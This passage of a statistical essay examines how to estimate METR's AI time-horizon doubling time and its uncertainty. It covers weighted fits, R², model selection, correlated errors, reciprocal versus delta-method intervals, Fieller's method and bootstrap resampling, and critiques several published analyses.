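Ordinary least squares treats all horizons as equally reliable. Weighted least squares gives each point a weight, usually one divided by the square of its standard error, and minimizes the weighted sum of squared residuals. The formula for the slope stays the same except that every sum and average includes the weights.

The weights come from METR's intervals for the seven TH1.1 horizons. The narrowest interval, for o3, runs from 74 to 201 minutes, a width of 1.4 doublings. The widest, for GPT-4 1106, runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, a width of 2.2 doublings. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the width, so o3 counts 2.4 times as much as GPT-4 1106. The weighted slope is 0.00720 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 139 days instead of 138.

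Kwa and colleagues likewise found that their result was not sensitive to the choice between the two methods. Weighting would change the slope much only if the weights differed far more, or if the heavily weighted models followed a different trend from the rest. Larger differences in weight have become more likely with the newest models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so that model would get about a sixth of o3's weight, and the most recent evidence would have little effect on a weighted fit.

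Weights based on measurement error alone can also give precisely measured models too much influence. Even a perfectly measured model may lie off the trend, because some developers are ahead of it and others behind. Adding the same allowance for these deviations to every model's squared measurement error makes the weights more equal and brings the result closer to the ordinary fit.

### What a high R² leaves open

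Reports of a trend often cite R², the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for. It is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared deviations from the line to the sum of squared deviations from the average. For the seven models, R² is 0.96. Kwa and colleagues report values of 0.96 or higher for their series, depending on the exact data and method.

R² is high in such series largely because they cover so many doublings. As a series gets longer, the squared deviations from the average grow, but the scatter around the line may not. Horizons from two seconds to 110 minutes differ by a factor of 3,300, so an error of a factor of 1.5 barely lowers R². The same error matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the doubling time is four months or six.

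R² and the number of models together determine the slope's relative standard error:

SE(b) / b = √((1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2))).

With seven models and an R² of 0.96, the standard error is 9% of the slope, so the 95% interval still extends 24% to either side of the slope. Three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, lie almost on a line, with an R² of 0.97, slightly higher than for all seven. But with only three points, the standard error has to be multiplied by 12.7 to get the 95% interval, which runs from −0.011 to 0.029 doublings per day. These three results alone therefore don't rule out that horizons were shrinking.

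A high R² also does not establish that the straight line is the right curve. Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 state-of-the-art models, for which the straight line has an R² of 0.98, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons in minutes. The curve typically missed them by only about five minutes. It was steepest on 6 June 2025 and would have leveled off at roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The S-curve therefore failed, but this was not apparent from its fit to the earlier models.

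### Which models enter the fit

Estimating a doubling time for "the best AI systems" requires a rule for which models count. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits its trend lines only to models whose horizon was higher than any before. A looser rule also includes models that came close to the record. Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models and four near-frontier ones. A line fitted to every model tested would describe the average tested model, and its slope would depend on how many small or cheap models the testers chose each year.

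Under TH1.1, only Claude Opus 4 fails the strict rule among the seven, because its 101 minutes came after o3's 121. Leaving it out barely changes the estimate, which becomes 137 days. GPT-4 1106 passes narrowly, with 3.6 minutes against 3.5 for the earlier GPT-4 version. If METR had measured 3.4 minutes instead, the rule would have excluded that model too, and the doubling time would have been 151 days. A difference of about 12 seconds would thus have moved the estimate by two weeks, although the intervals for both GPT-4 versions extend from less than two minutes to about seven. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best.

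The looser rule avoids such abrupt changes, and over a long period it has little effect on the estimate. METR's comparison table has TH1 horizons for five models besides the seven: Claude Sonnet 4 (75 minutes), Grok 4 (109), Claude Opus 4.1 (114), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (122) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173). A line through all twelve gives a doubling time of 182 days, and one through the nine that set a record gives 178. Both are longer than 138 days because TH1 shows slower growth than TH1.1. The three models that did not set a record each had a horizon more than half the record at the time.

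A much weaker model would distort the estimate more. If someone added to the seven a small model with a horizon of 30 minutes, released on the same day as GPT-5, the TH1.1 doubling time would rise from 138 to 152 days, even though the frontier had not changed. When METR moved to TH1.1, it left out some models that had been far from the frontier at release because it considered them unlikely to affect the trend. Leaving them out is reasonable if the trend is meant to describe the frontier.

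Keeping only records has the drawback of favoring overestimates. If two equally capable models appear in the same month, the one whose horizon METR happens to overestimate is more likely to set a record. Developers release far more competing models now than in 2019 or 2023, so recent records are more likely to be overestimates, which makes growth look too fast. An equal bias at all dates would raise the whole line without changing its slope.

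METR's own data give an idea of the size of this bias. METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both its old and new evaluation software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Across the five models, the differences correspond to a random error of about a quarter of a doubling per measurement. Among five equally capable models, the highest measured horizon would then be about 0.3 doublings too high on average. If all five 2025 models in the table were overestimated by this much and neither GPT-4 version was, the true doubling time would be 146 days instead of 138. The actual bias is probably smaller, since seven of the ten 2025 models with a TH1 horizon set a record, which leaves little room for selecting models with lucky measurements.

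METR doesn't test every important model. It skips some releases because it lacks capacity, and it gives priority to evaluations that feed into assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. These gaps make the estimate less precise, but they distort the slope only if the missing models tend to lie above or below the line and do so more in some years than in others.

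### Models that share their errors

The standard error of 0.00067 is calculated as if the seven models were independent observations. They are not, because METR tested all of them on the same tasks. They also come from only two developers, who build new models using the data, methods and sometimes the code of earlier ones. The two versions of GPT-4 are especially closely related.

Whether this makes the slope less certain depends on which models share an error. If every pair of models has the same error correlation ρ, the slope's true standard error is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors of the same size, so a positive correlation makes the slope more precise. Kwa and colleagues have roughly this situation in mind when they trust the slope more than any single horizon. METR similarly says that comparisons between models are somewhat more accurate than one would infer from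 the intervals around each horizon.

Errors shared only by models of the same period have the opposite effect. The five 2025 models have horizons between one and six hours, so their estimates depend heavily on the same few long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 TH1.1 tasks that take eight hours or more. An error in the stated lengths of the long tasks would shift all five horizons together but hardly affect those of the two GPT-4 versions.

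If this shared error makes the five horizons half a doubling too long, the slope is 9% too steep and the true doubling time is 151 days. Raising all the late points and none of the early ones looks almost the same as faster growth, so the fitted line absorbs about 90% of the error's sum of squares, and only the remaining 10% appears as scatter around the line. The t interval is calculated from this scatter, so it misses most of the uncertainty from the shared error.

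A common way to express the loss is an effective number of observations. For the average of n values with correlation ρ it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information about their average as 1.7 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5 among the 2025 models and between the two GPT-4 versions, but zero between the two groups, the standard error of the slope rises by 34%, from 0.00067 to 0.00090, and the interval widens to about 0.0049 to 0.0096 doublings per day.

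The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and seven points are far too few to estimate it. The average correlation of 0.73 that Kwa and colleagues report can't replace it, because that correlation measures how much models tend to succeed on the same tasks, and they would do so to some extent even if METR's horizons contained no error.

Nguyen and Fithian discuss the same issue one step earlier, where METR fits a success curve to each model's attempts. They call the assumption that the attempts are independent "certainly wrong", but add that this need not make the fitted curves wrong. Similarly, in a least-squares fit, correlated errors that average out to zero at every date leave the slope right on average but make its stated precision unreliable. One remedy is to calculate the uncertainty from the tasks, by changing the task set for all models at once and fitting the line again, so that errors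 the models share carry through to the slope.

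## Turning an interval for the slope into an interval for the doubling time

The fit to the seven models gave a slope of 0.00725 doublings per day, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0055 to 0.0090. Most readers want the uncertainty in days. Dividing 1 by each end of the interval converts it to days per doubling, but the new interval is no longer symmetric around the estimate, and the conversion needs more care when the slope might be zero.

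### Inverting the two ends

Suppose the interval for the slope runs from L to U and both are positive. A steeper slope means a shorter doubling time, so the ends swap places:

1/U ≤ D ≤ 1/L.

For the seven models, the interval for the slope runs from 0.00552 to 0.00897 doublings per day. Taking reciprocals gives an interval of 111 to 181 days for the doubling time, around an estimate of 138 days.

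The interval for the doubling time has the same coverage as the interval for the slope. The true doubling time lies between 1/U and 1/L exactly when the true slope lies between L and U. So if the interval for the slope contains the true slope in 95% of repetitions of the study, the interval for the doubling time contains the true doubling time in those same repetitions.

The interval extends 27 days below the estimate and 43 days above it. If D is the estimated doubling time and r is the slope's margin of error divided by the slope (here 0.24), the interval runs from D/(1 + r) to D/(1 − r). As r approaches one, the lower end approaches half the estimate, while the upper end grows without limit. A noisy series can therefore rule out very fast growth but put almost no upper limit on the doubling time.

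Some published intervals have this shape. Moss refitted METR's data with a Bayesian model and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. This is 2.8 doublings per year, with an interval from 2.4 to 3.2, which is almost symmetric. Kwa and colleagues' interval, 166 to 240 days around an estimate of 207, instead extends further toward shorter doubling times. They used a bootstrap, which doesn't assume that the errors in the slope are symmetric.

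### The delta method

Many statistics programs report a standard error for the doubling time itself. They usually get it from the delta method, which replaces the curve D = 1/b with its tangent at the estimate. If the estimated slope is off by a small amount ε, then

1/(b + ε) = (1/b) × (1 − ε/b + (ε/b)² − …).

The delta method keeps the first two terms and drops the rest. An error of ε in the slope then changes the doubling time by −ε/b², which gives

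SE(D) ≈ SE(b) / b² = 0.00067 / 0.00725² = 12.8 days.

The doubling time's standard error is 9% of the doubling time, just as the slope's standard error is 9% of the slope. With the multiplier of 2.57 for seven models, the interval is 138 ± 33 days, or 105 to 171 days.

Both ends of the delta interval are lower than those of the reciprocal interval. The largest term that the method drops, (ε/b)², is positive whether the slope is too steep or too shallow, so leaving it out makes the doubling time too short in both cases. Under the t distribution of the slope, the delta interval has a 4.6% chance of falling entirely below the true doubling time and a 1.0% chance of falling entirely above it, instead of 2.5% each. The total is close to the intended 5%, but someone who mainly wants to know how slow the trend could be gets an upper limit that is too low.

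The gap widens quickly as the slope becomes less certain. In the table, the estimate stays at 138 days and only the slope's margin of error changes.

| Margin of error as a share of the slope | Reciprocal interval (days) | Delta interval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 to 153 | 124 to 152 |
| 25% | 110 to 184 | 104 to 173 |
| 50% | 92 to 276 | 69 to 207 |
| 90% | 73 to 1,380 | 14 to 262 |

Franz (2007) tested the delta method in simulations for *Ratios*, a guide for researchers who divide one measured quantity by another. The method worked well when the denominator's standard error was less than a third of the denominator's value. The seven-model slope easily meets this condition. Franz also reworked a published dataset in which the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero. The delta method and the other shortcuts gave upper limits below 10 for the ratio, while the exact method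 gave 498.

Applying the delta method to the logarithm of the doubling time is a reasonable compromise. The margin of error is then a factor instead of a number of days, so the lower end of the interval can never be negative. Here the factor is 1.27 in either direction, which gives an interval of 109 to 175 days. But the reciprocal interval requires no approximation and is no more work, so there is little reason to use either version of the delta method for a single fitted line.

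### When the slope's interval includes zero

The last three models in the table, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out within 186 days of each other. A line through their TH1.1 horizons has a slope of 0.0087 doublings per day, which is a doubling time of 115 days. With three points the multiplier is 12.7, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.022 to 0.040.

Inverting the two ends of the interval gives −45 and 25 days, but the range between them contains exactly the values that the data exclude. The fastest growth in the interval, a slope of 0.040, gives a doubling time of 25 days. As the slope falls toward zero, the doubling time rises without limit. At zero there is no growth and no doubling time. Below zero the horizons shrink, and the reciprocal without its minus sign is the time in which they halve. The steepest decline in the interval halves them every 45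 days.

The three results are therefore compatible with any doubling time above 25 days, with no growth, and with a decline with a halving time of at least 45 days. No single interval in days can express this, so reports should give the slope instead, which lies between about −8 and 14 doublings per year.

The delta method hides the problem. It gives an interval of 115 ± 407 days, or −292 to 522 days. This includes a doubling time of one day, which the slope's interval rules out, but not one of two years, which the slope's interval allows. The negative lower limit would be the only warning in a statistics program's output.

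A wide interval like this doesn't suggest that progress stopped in 2025. The assumption of a constant trend since 2023 allows the other four models to narrow the interval to 111 to 181 days.

### The link to Fieller's method

A doubling time is one divided by the slope, and statisticians have an exact method for such ratios that goes back to Fieller's work in the 1930s. The method allows both the numerator and the denominator to be uncertain. Suppose their estimates are y and x. If the true ratio is ρ, then y − ρx differs from zero only by chance. Fieller's method divides this difference by its standard error and keeps every ρ for which the result lies between minus and plus the usual t multiplier.

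For a doubling time, y is exactly 1 and x is the slope b. The condition becomes

|1 − ρb| ≤ t × |ρ| × SE(b),

where t is the multiplier. Dividing both sides by |ρ| gives |1/ρ − b| ≤ t × SE(b), which says that 1/ρ has to lie in the slope's interval. Fieller's method and the reciprocal interval are therefore identical here.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove that Fieller's method has exactly the stated coverage for normally distributed data, using a picture that also explains the odd result for three models. Put the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical one. Each ratio is then the steepness of a straight line from the origin. The uncertain estimates form an ellipse, and the confidence set consists of the steepness of every line from the origin that hits it.

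With a numerator of exactly 1, the ellipse shrinks to a horizontal segment at height 1, from L to U. If the whole segment lies to the right of the vertical axis, the lines that hit it have a steepness between 1/U and 1/L. If the segment crosses the vertical axis, the lines get steeper without limit as they approach the axis, and on the other side they slope downward. The set of doubling times then has two pieces that stretch to infinity in opposite directions. Fieller's method can also exclude no values, but only when the numerator could be zero, so this can't happen with a doubling time.

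Von Luxburg and Franz report earlier work showing that any method that always returns a finite interval for a ratio can fall short of its stated coverage by an arbitrarily large amount, because the data sometimes leave the ratio without a limit. Researchers have often preferred such methods because unlimited intervals look like a defect.

Forecasting when a trend will reach a given level requires the full version of Fieller's method, because the height and slope of the line are both uncertain. The line through the seven models reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in late October 2027. Fieller's method gives a 95% interval from late March 2027 to early October 2028, or from seven months before the estimate to eleven months after it. The delta method gives early February 2027 to mid-July 2028, which is again too early at both ends. Both intervals assume that the straight line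 continues, and they apply to the trend; individual models may reach the level sooner or later.

### Why the mean of simulated doubling times can be meaningless

Another way to get an interval is to simulate many slopes that are consistent with the data, convert each into a doubling time, and summarize the results. Franz explains that if the simulated slopes follow a normal distribution, the distribution of doubling times has no mean or standard deviation, so neither can serve as the summary.

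The mean doubling time has no finite value because of the slopes near zero. Slopes between 0.0001 and 0.0002 have doubling times of 5,000 to 10,000 days. Slopes between 0.00005 and 0.0001 are about half as common, but their doubling times are twice as long, so they add about as much to the mean. The next band toward zero is half as wide and adds about the same amount, and there are infinitely many such bands. A finite simulation always gives a finite mean, but in a noisy series that mean depends mostly on how close to zero the nearest draw falls, and it doesn't stabilize with more draws.

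How much this matters depends on how many standard errors the slope is from zero. The seven-model slope is almost eleven standard errors above zero, so a simulation with normal errors would almost never produce a slope near or below zero, and the mean doubling time would be about 139 days. With only the last three models, about one simulated slope in twelve would be negative if the draws follow the t distribution for three points.

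Cancer researchers ran into this problem because they describe tumors by their doubling times. *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level* (Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues, 2009) simulated two groups of 100 tumors each. The growth rates averaged 1.02% a day in the first group and 1.38% in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Yet the mean doubling times were almost equal, at 66 and 63 days. The doubling times in the first group had a standard deviation of 166 days, mainly because one tumor shrank by 0.05% a day and so had a doubling time of −1,412 days. Without that tumor, the group's mean would have been 81 days.

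The medians are much more accurate. The median growth rates in the two groups correspond to doubling times of 69 and 51 days, close to the 69 and 46 days set in the simulation. A median depends on the order of the values, not on how extreme the largest one is, and taking reciprocals of positive numbers only reverses that order.

Negative slopes belong at the slow end, but a program that sorts the doubling times puts the negative ones first, as if they were the fastest. For the last three models, this would lower the median from 115 to 107 days. Sorting the slopes first, then converting the median and the percentiles that form the ends of the interval to doubling times, avoids this mistake.

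Mehrara and colleagues also reanalyzed measurements of a blood marker in 12 prostate cancer patients. After treatment, the marker was still rising in ten patients and falling very slowly in the other two. The mean of the 12 doubling times is −60 months, which would mean the marker was typically falling. But the average growth rate was 10% a month, or a doubling time of seven months. The improvement after treatment was statistically significant when they compared growth rates, but not when they compared doubling times. They recommend reporting growth rates in all such studies.

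### Averaging doubling times

Averages can mislead even when every slope is positive and known exactly, because averaging the slopes and averaging the doubling times can give different results. Suppose one estimate of AI progress is three doublings a year and another is six. The average slope is 4.5 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of 2.67 months. The two doubling times are four months and two months, and their average is three months.

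Both calculations are reasonable, but for different questions. If horizons grow at three doublings a year for six months and then at six doublings a year for another six, they double 4.5 times in the year, so the average doubling time is 2.67 months. If they instead double ten times at the slow pace, which takes 40 months, and ten times at the fast pace, which takes 20, the average is three months per doubling. Forecasts usually concern a period of calendar time, and for those the average of the slopes is the right one.

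The average of the doubling times is never shorter than the doubling time of the average slope, and the two are equal only when all the estimates are equal. The gap is small when the estimates are similar. For example, doubling times of 131 and 165 days have an average of 148 days, while the average of their slopes gives a doubling time of 146 days. When one slope is close to zero, its doubling time is so long that it largely determines the average doubling time.

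### How much faster is 131 days than 165?

The same confusion arises when people compare two rates of progress. METR reported that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days under TH1.1, compared with 165 days under TH1, and described progress as 20% more rapid. The doubling time fell by 21%, but the rate rose by 26%, from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings per year. The percentages differ because the rate is the reciprocal of the doubling time.

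If the doubling time falls by a fraction f, the rate rises by a fraction f/(1 − f). The two fractions are nearly equal for small changes but diverge as the changes get larger. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* describes a 50% drop in the doubling time, from seven months to about 3.5, and correctly calls this twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

A third measure is the factor by which horizons grow in a year. In METR's comparison it rises from 4.6 to 6.9, an increase of 50%. The change between METR's task sets can therefore be described as 21%, 26% or 50%, all of which are arithmetically correct. For exponential growth, 26% is the natural meaning of "faster" because it is the change in the slope of the line on METR's logarithmic chart.

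Differences in days are no better as a guide, because the same difference represents a larger change in pace when the doubling time is shorter. Shortening a 210-day doubling time by 30 days adds 0.29 doublings per year, while shortening a 130-day doubling time by 30 days adds 0.84.

### A screen that keeps the narrow intervals

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth increases its risks. They support this with doubling times for measures such as training compute, investment and patents. They fitted a line to the logarithms of each of 298 series with at least five observations, then inverted the ends of the slope's 95% interval to get a reciprocal interval for the doubling time.

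For private investment in AI robotics, with seven yearly values, this gives a doubling time of 9.5 months with an interval from 6.1 to 21.9. The interval extends more than three times as far above the estimate as below it. In doublings per year, the same result is 1.26, with a symmetric interval from 0.55 to 1.97. The conversion is correct even though it makes the interval asymmetric.

O'Neill and colleagues then kept only the series that met four conditions: an R² of at least 0.5, a positive doubling time, an interval with only positive values, and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time. This left 158 of the 298 series, and they chose 12 of those for their chart.

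The last condition, that the interval be narrower than twice the doubling time, holds only if the slope's margin of error is less than 62% of the slope. Almost any clear trend in a series of 47 points meets this condition. A series of five points needs an R² of about 0.90 to meet it, so the stated minimum R² of 0.5 has no effect there.

Short series can pass by luck. Suppose many five-point series have a true slope of three standard errors. Only about 23% of them would pass, mostly those whose points happened to lie unusually close to a line or whose estimated slope was too steep. Among those that passed, the estimated slope would be about 22% too steep on average, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 85% of the time. If the series had no real growth, few would pass, but every one that did would have an interval that excludes the true value. Franz warns that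 if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite, the coverage of the intervals they report can be arbitrarily low.

The shortest time on the chart comes from a series with the minimum of five points. It tracks the size of the smallest language model that scores above 60% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from April 2022 to April 2024. That size halved every 3.3 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 5.1. The series comfortably passes the R² cutoff, with an R² of 0.96, and its interval is about as wide as expected from the t multiplier for five points.

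The interval still understates the uncertainty in the 3.3-month estimate, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong. The size of the smallest successful model so far can only go down, so the series was certain to have a downward trend, and its points are not independent. The calculation also treats the series as if it had been chosen in advance, when it is one of 158 that passed the screen. The screen matters much less for the chart's estimate that training compute doubles every 5.3 months, which is based on 47 models and has an interval from 5.1 to 5.5.

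O'Neill and colleagues state their conditions and describe the 12 measures as selected ones that grow exponentially. The chart is not evidence that AI measures in general grow this way, because the screen removed any series that didn't. Listing all 298 slopes with their intervals, including the negative ones, would show whether they do.

### From a doubling time back to a growth rate

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) makes the opposite conversion, from a doubling time to a growth rate. Tadepalli examines whether AI could speed up AI research in a self-sustaining way, without more computers or researchers. One input is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, which comes from the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days.

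The growth rate uses natural logarithms, so a doubling counts as ln 2, or 0.693:

g = 0.693 × 365 / 131 = 1.93 per year.

The ends of the interval swap again, so the longest doubling time, 161 days, gives the lowest rate, 1.57 per year, and the shortest, 107 days, gives the highest, 2.36 per year. A rate of 1.93 means horizons grow by a factor of e^1.93, or 6.9, in a year.

Tadepalli then draws the rate at random from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. This is a good choice because METR's interval is nearly symmetric in terms of factors (131 is 1.22 times 107, and 161 is 1.23 times 131). The reciprocal of a log-normal quantity is also log-normal, so simulating rates gives the same result as simulating doubling times. All the draws are positive, and the mean exists. However, the distribution rules out zero growth in advance, which is harmless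 for this series but would be a problem for the last three models.

The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing which period to measure. METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is 196 days, which corresponds to a rate of 1.29, well below the bottom of Tadepalli's range. Tadepalli prefers the later period because AI systems have only recently begun to do research tasks. The choice hardly affects the paper's conclusion, which requires capability progress to exceed 1 in the model. The estimate is 3.45, and it would be about 2.3 with the slower rate.

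The choice between averaging rates and averaging times matters far more for the paper's second condition, on how quickly the computation needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls. Tadepalli combines four estimates, with yearly rates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, giving the first a weight of one half and the others a sixth each. The weighted average rate is 0.92, which means that the computation needed halves every nine months. Averaging the corresponding halving times of about 7, 8, 9 and 92 months with the same weights gives 22 months.

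The model's threshold for efficiency is also 1. Averaging the rates gives 1.07, just above the threshold, while averaging the halving times would give 0.44. A weighted geometric mean of the rates, which treats doubling a rate and halving it as equally large differences, gives 0.83. Averaging the rates is defensible, since one very slow estimate would outweigh the other three in an average of halving times. But because the estimates differ by a factor of 13, the result depends on how they are averaged as well as on the data. Efficiency is above the threshold in 56% of the draws in Tadepalli's simulations, which reflect some of this uncertainty.

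## Resampling tasks, runs and models with the bootstrap

The t interval for the seven models, 111 to 181 days, comes from a formula that assumes independent, normally distributed deviations with equal variance. A bootstrap doesn't need this formula. In a time-horizon dataset, it can resample any of the models, their deviations from the line, the tasks, and the attempts at each task. Each choice captures a different source of random variation, so two correct bootstraps of the same data can give different intervals.

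### Redrawing the models

The simplest version treats each model as one observation and keeps its release date and horizon together. The analyst draws seven models at random from the original seven, with replacement, then fits a line and records the slope. A draw might contain GPT-4 1106 twice, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 twice and Claude Opus 4.5, and omit GPT-4 0314 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The line fitted to this draw has a slope of 0.0089 doublings per day, so the doubling time is 112 days instead of 138.

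Each model is missing from (6/7)⁷, or 34%, of the draws. The two GPT-4 versions affect the fit most because they have high leverage, and the draws fall into four groups depending on whether they include both versions, only one or the other, or neither.

| GPT-4 versions in the draw | Share of draws | Typical doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 138 |
| Only GPT-4 0314 | 24% | 153 |
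| Only GPT-4 1106 | 24% | 113 |
| Neither | 9.5% | 118 |

The middle 95% of the doubling times runs from roughly 105 to 160 days. Most of the fastest 2.5% of draws contain neither GPT-4 version, so they cover only nine months of 2025 and their doubling times vary widely. Most of the slowest 2.5% contain GPT-4 0314 but not GPT-4 1106. Both ends of the range are lower than those of the t interval, the fast end slightly and the slow end by about 20 days.

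Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls redrawing observations "just plain dangerous" in regressions with several explanatory variables. A draw can omit a small group entirely. It can also include only one or two of the group's members, and the software then returns a very unstable estimate without warning. The two models from 2023 are such a group, even though the regression has only one explanatory variable.

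One could fix this by always drawing two models from 2023 and five from 2025, but the bootstrap would then underestimate the error. The standard error it gives for an average is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the size of the group one draws from, not of the whole dataset. Hesterberg came across this problem in a survey of welfare cheating by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The survey had two people in each stratum, so the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), or 29%. The part of the error that comes from the two GPT-4 versions would be underestimated by the same amount.

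### Redrawing the deviations

The other standard method keeps all seven release dates and resamples only the residuals, which are the deviations from the line fitted to the original results. They range from +0.74 doublings for GPT-4 0314 to −0.94 for GPT-4 1106. Each model then gets an artificial result equal to the line's value at its release date plus a residual drawn at random from the seven. Fitting a line to the seven artificial results gives one new slope.

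This method keeps the year 2023 in every draw. Hesterberg generally prefers it for regressions because the spacing of the dates is known and determines how precise the slope can be. The usual standard error treats the dates as fixed for the same reason.

Resampling the deviations assumes that they are interchangeable. GPT-5 can receive GPT-4 1106's deviation of −0.94, although no 2025 model lies more than a third of a doubling from the line. Hesterberg suggests drawing each deviation from observations with similar dates if the scatter varies, but 2023 has only two models, which leaves very few deviations to draw from.

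For the seven models, redrawing deviations gives an interval of about 119 to 162 days. In terms of the slope, this is only 64% as wide as the t interval, and there are two reasons. The t interval divides the sum of squared deviations by five, whereas the bootstrap in effect divides by seven, which shrinks the spread by √(5/7). The percentiles also behave like a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.57. Together this makes

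√(5/7) × 1.96/2.57 = 0.64.

If the true errors are normal, such an interval contains the true slope about 84% of the time, not 95%.

### From redrawn slopes to days

The 95% percentile interval runs from the 250th-lowest to the 250th-highest of 10,000 resampled slopes. Taking reciprocals to convert positive slopes to doubling times only reverses their order, so the same two draws set the limits whether the percentiles are taken before or after the conversion.

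A percentile interval is the same whether one calculates it from a quantity or from its logarithm, but an interval based on standard errors can change. Hesterberg gives an example from medicine, in which people with high blood pressure developed heart disease about 2.1 times as often as people with low blood pressure. The percentile interval for this ratio is 1.31 to 3.70 by either calculation. An interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side runs from 0.89 to 3.31 if calculated from the ratio, and from 1.25 to 3.51 if calculated from the logarithm and converted back to a ratio. Only the first of these two intervals includes a ratio of one, which would mean no difference between the groups.

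Percentiles are also less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme draws, which can distort the mean doubling time. About one draw of models in 6,500 contains only the two GPT-4 versions, which gives a doubling time of 16 years, and equally few contain only o3 and Claude Opus 4, which gives horizons that shrink over time. In 10,000 draws there will typically be one or two of each, too few to move the 250th value from either end much.

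More draws make the interval more reproducible but add no information about AI. Hesterberg calculates that it takes about 15,000 draws to be 95% sure that the share of draws beyond a limit of the interval is between 2.25% and 2.75%. Common advice in the 1990s was to use 1,000 draws, but he recommends 10,000 for routine use because two people who analyze the same data should get the same answer.

### METR's three-level bootstrap

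METR's interval of 166 to 240 days comes from redrawing the test results instead of the finished horizons. Each of the 10,000 repetitions works as follows:

1. Draw task families with replacement, as many as the task set contains.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement from those the model made.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit each model's success curve again and find its new horizon.
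5. Fit a line to the logarithms of the new horizons and record the slope.

Without the first step, the interval would be too narrow, because tasks in the same family are not independent evidence.

Luck in the attempts adds little to the uncertainty. Only about a third of METR's tasks close to GPT-5's horizon had mixed results. If the model succeeds half the time on those tasks and makes eight attempts at each, luck accounts for only about 6% of the variance in its average success rate, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest.

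Resampling at the lower levels counts some luck twice. A task's recorded success rate already reflects lucky and unlucky attempts, so redrawing the tasks includes that luck, and redrawing the attempts adds it again. In the GPT-5 example, this widens the interval by about 3%. Redrawing task families and then the tasks within them causes the same double counting, and the effect there may be somewhat larger.

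METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model to get the intervals around single horizons. An interval for the slope needs the same redrawn tasks for all models, so that it includes the errors the models share. The effect of these shared errors can be estimated from the published intervals for the seven TH1.1 horizons, which correspond to a standard error of about half a doubling for each model.

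| How the seven models share measurement errors | Margin of error for the slope | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 between all models | 12% | 124 to 156 |
| Independent errors | 16% | 119 to 165 |
| Correlation of 0.5 only within 2023 and within 2025 | 21% | 114 to 175 |

The first row is the case that Kwa and colleagues describe. METR's interval for the TH1.1 trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days around an estimate of 131, a margin of about 19% on the slow side and 22% on the fast side. These margins are closest to those in the last row. The comparison is rough because METR's fit uses eleven models, but it suggests that much of the error affects models from one period and has little effect on those from another.

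### Another task set or another set of releases

Resampling tasks shows how much the doubling time would have varied if METR had tested the same models on other tasks of the same kind. Resampling models, or their deviations from the trend, shows how much it would have varied if developers had released other models, some further ahead of the trend and some further behind. METR's published intervals cover only the first kind of variation, because all 10,000 repetitions contain the same models with the same release dates.

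Whether to treat the models as fixed depends on how the estimate will be used. A historian who wants to know how fast the horizons of these models grew can treat them as fixed, since no other releases happened. A forecaster has to consider whether the same underlying pace could have produced a somewhat different series of models, because the next models will also be ahead of the trend or behind it. METR's interval leaves out this variation, which is a source of error in forecasts.

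The fit gives an estimate of the missing part of the error. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for their twelve frontier models. At 0.96, the t interval for the slope extends 14% to either side, which gives a doubling time between 181 and 242 days. Their bootstrap over tasks gives a margin of about 19%. If the two errors were independent, the combined margin would be 24%, or about 167 to 272 days. Since they overlap, 24% is an upper limit, and the choice of tasks is the larger source of uncertainty in this series.

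The intervals for METR's two task sets are consistent with the choice of tasks being the main source of uncertainty. For the period since 2023, the doubling-time interval is 129 to 211 days with TH1 and 107 to 161 days with TH1.1. On a log scale, the newer interval is 17% narrower, even though fewer models went into the fit. The increase from 170 to 228 tasks should narrow the interval by about 14% if the tasks are equally informative.

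An interval that allows for a different choice of tasks is unsuitable for comparing two results on the same tasks. When METR (2026) tested its old and new evaluation software on the TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, well within the interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes. Judged by that interval, the difference was undetectable, but when METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. The task-by-task comparison is much more sensitive because an easy task is easy under both versions, so the effect of which tasks were chosen largely cancels out.

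### Perturbing one source at a time

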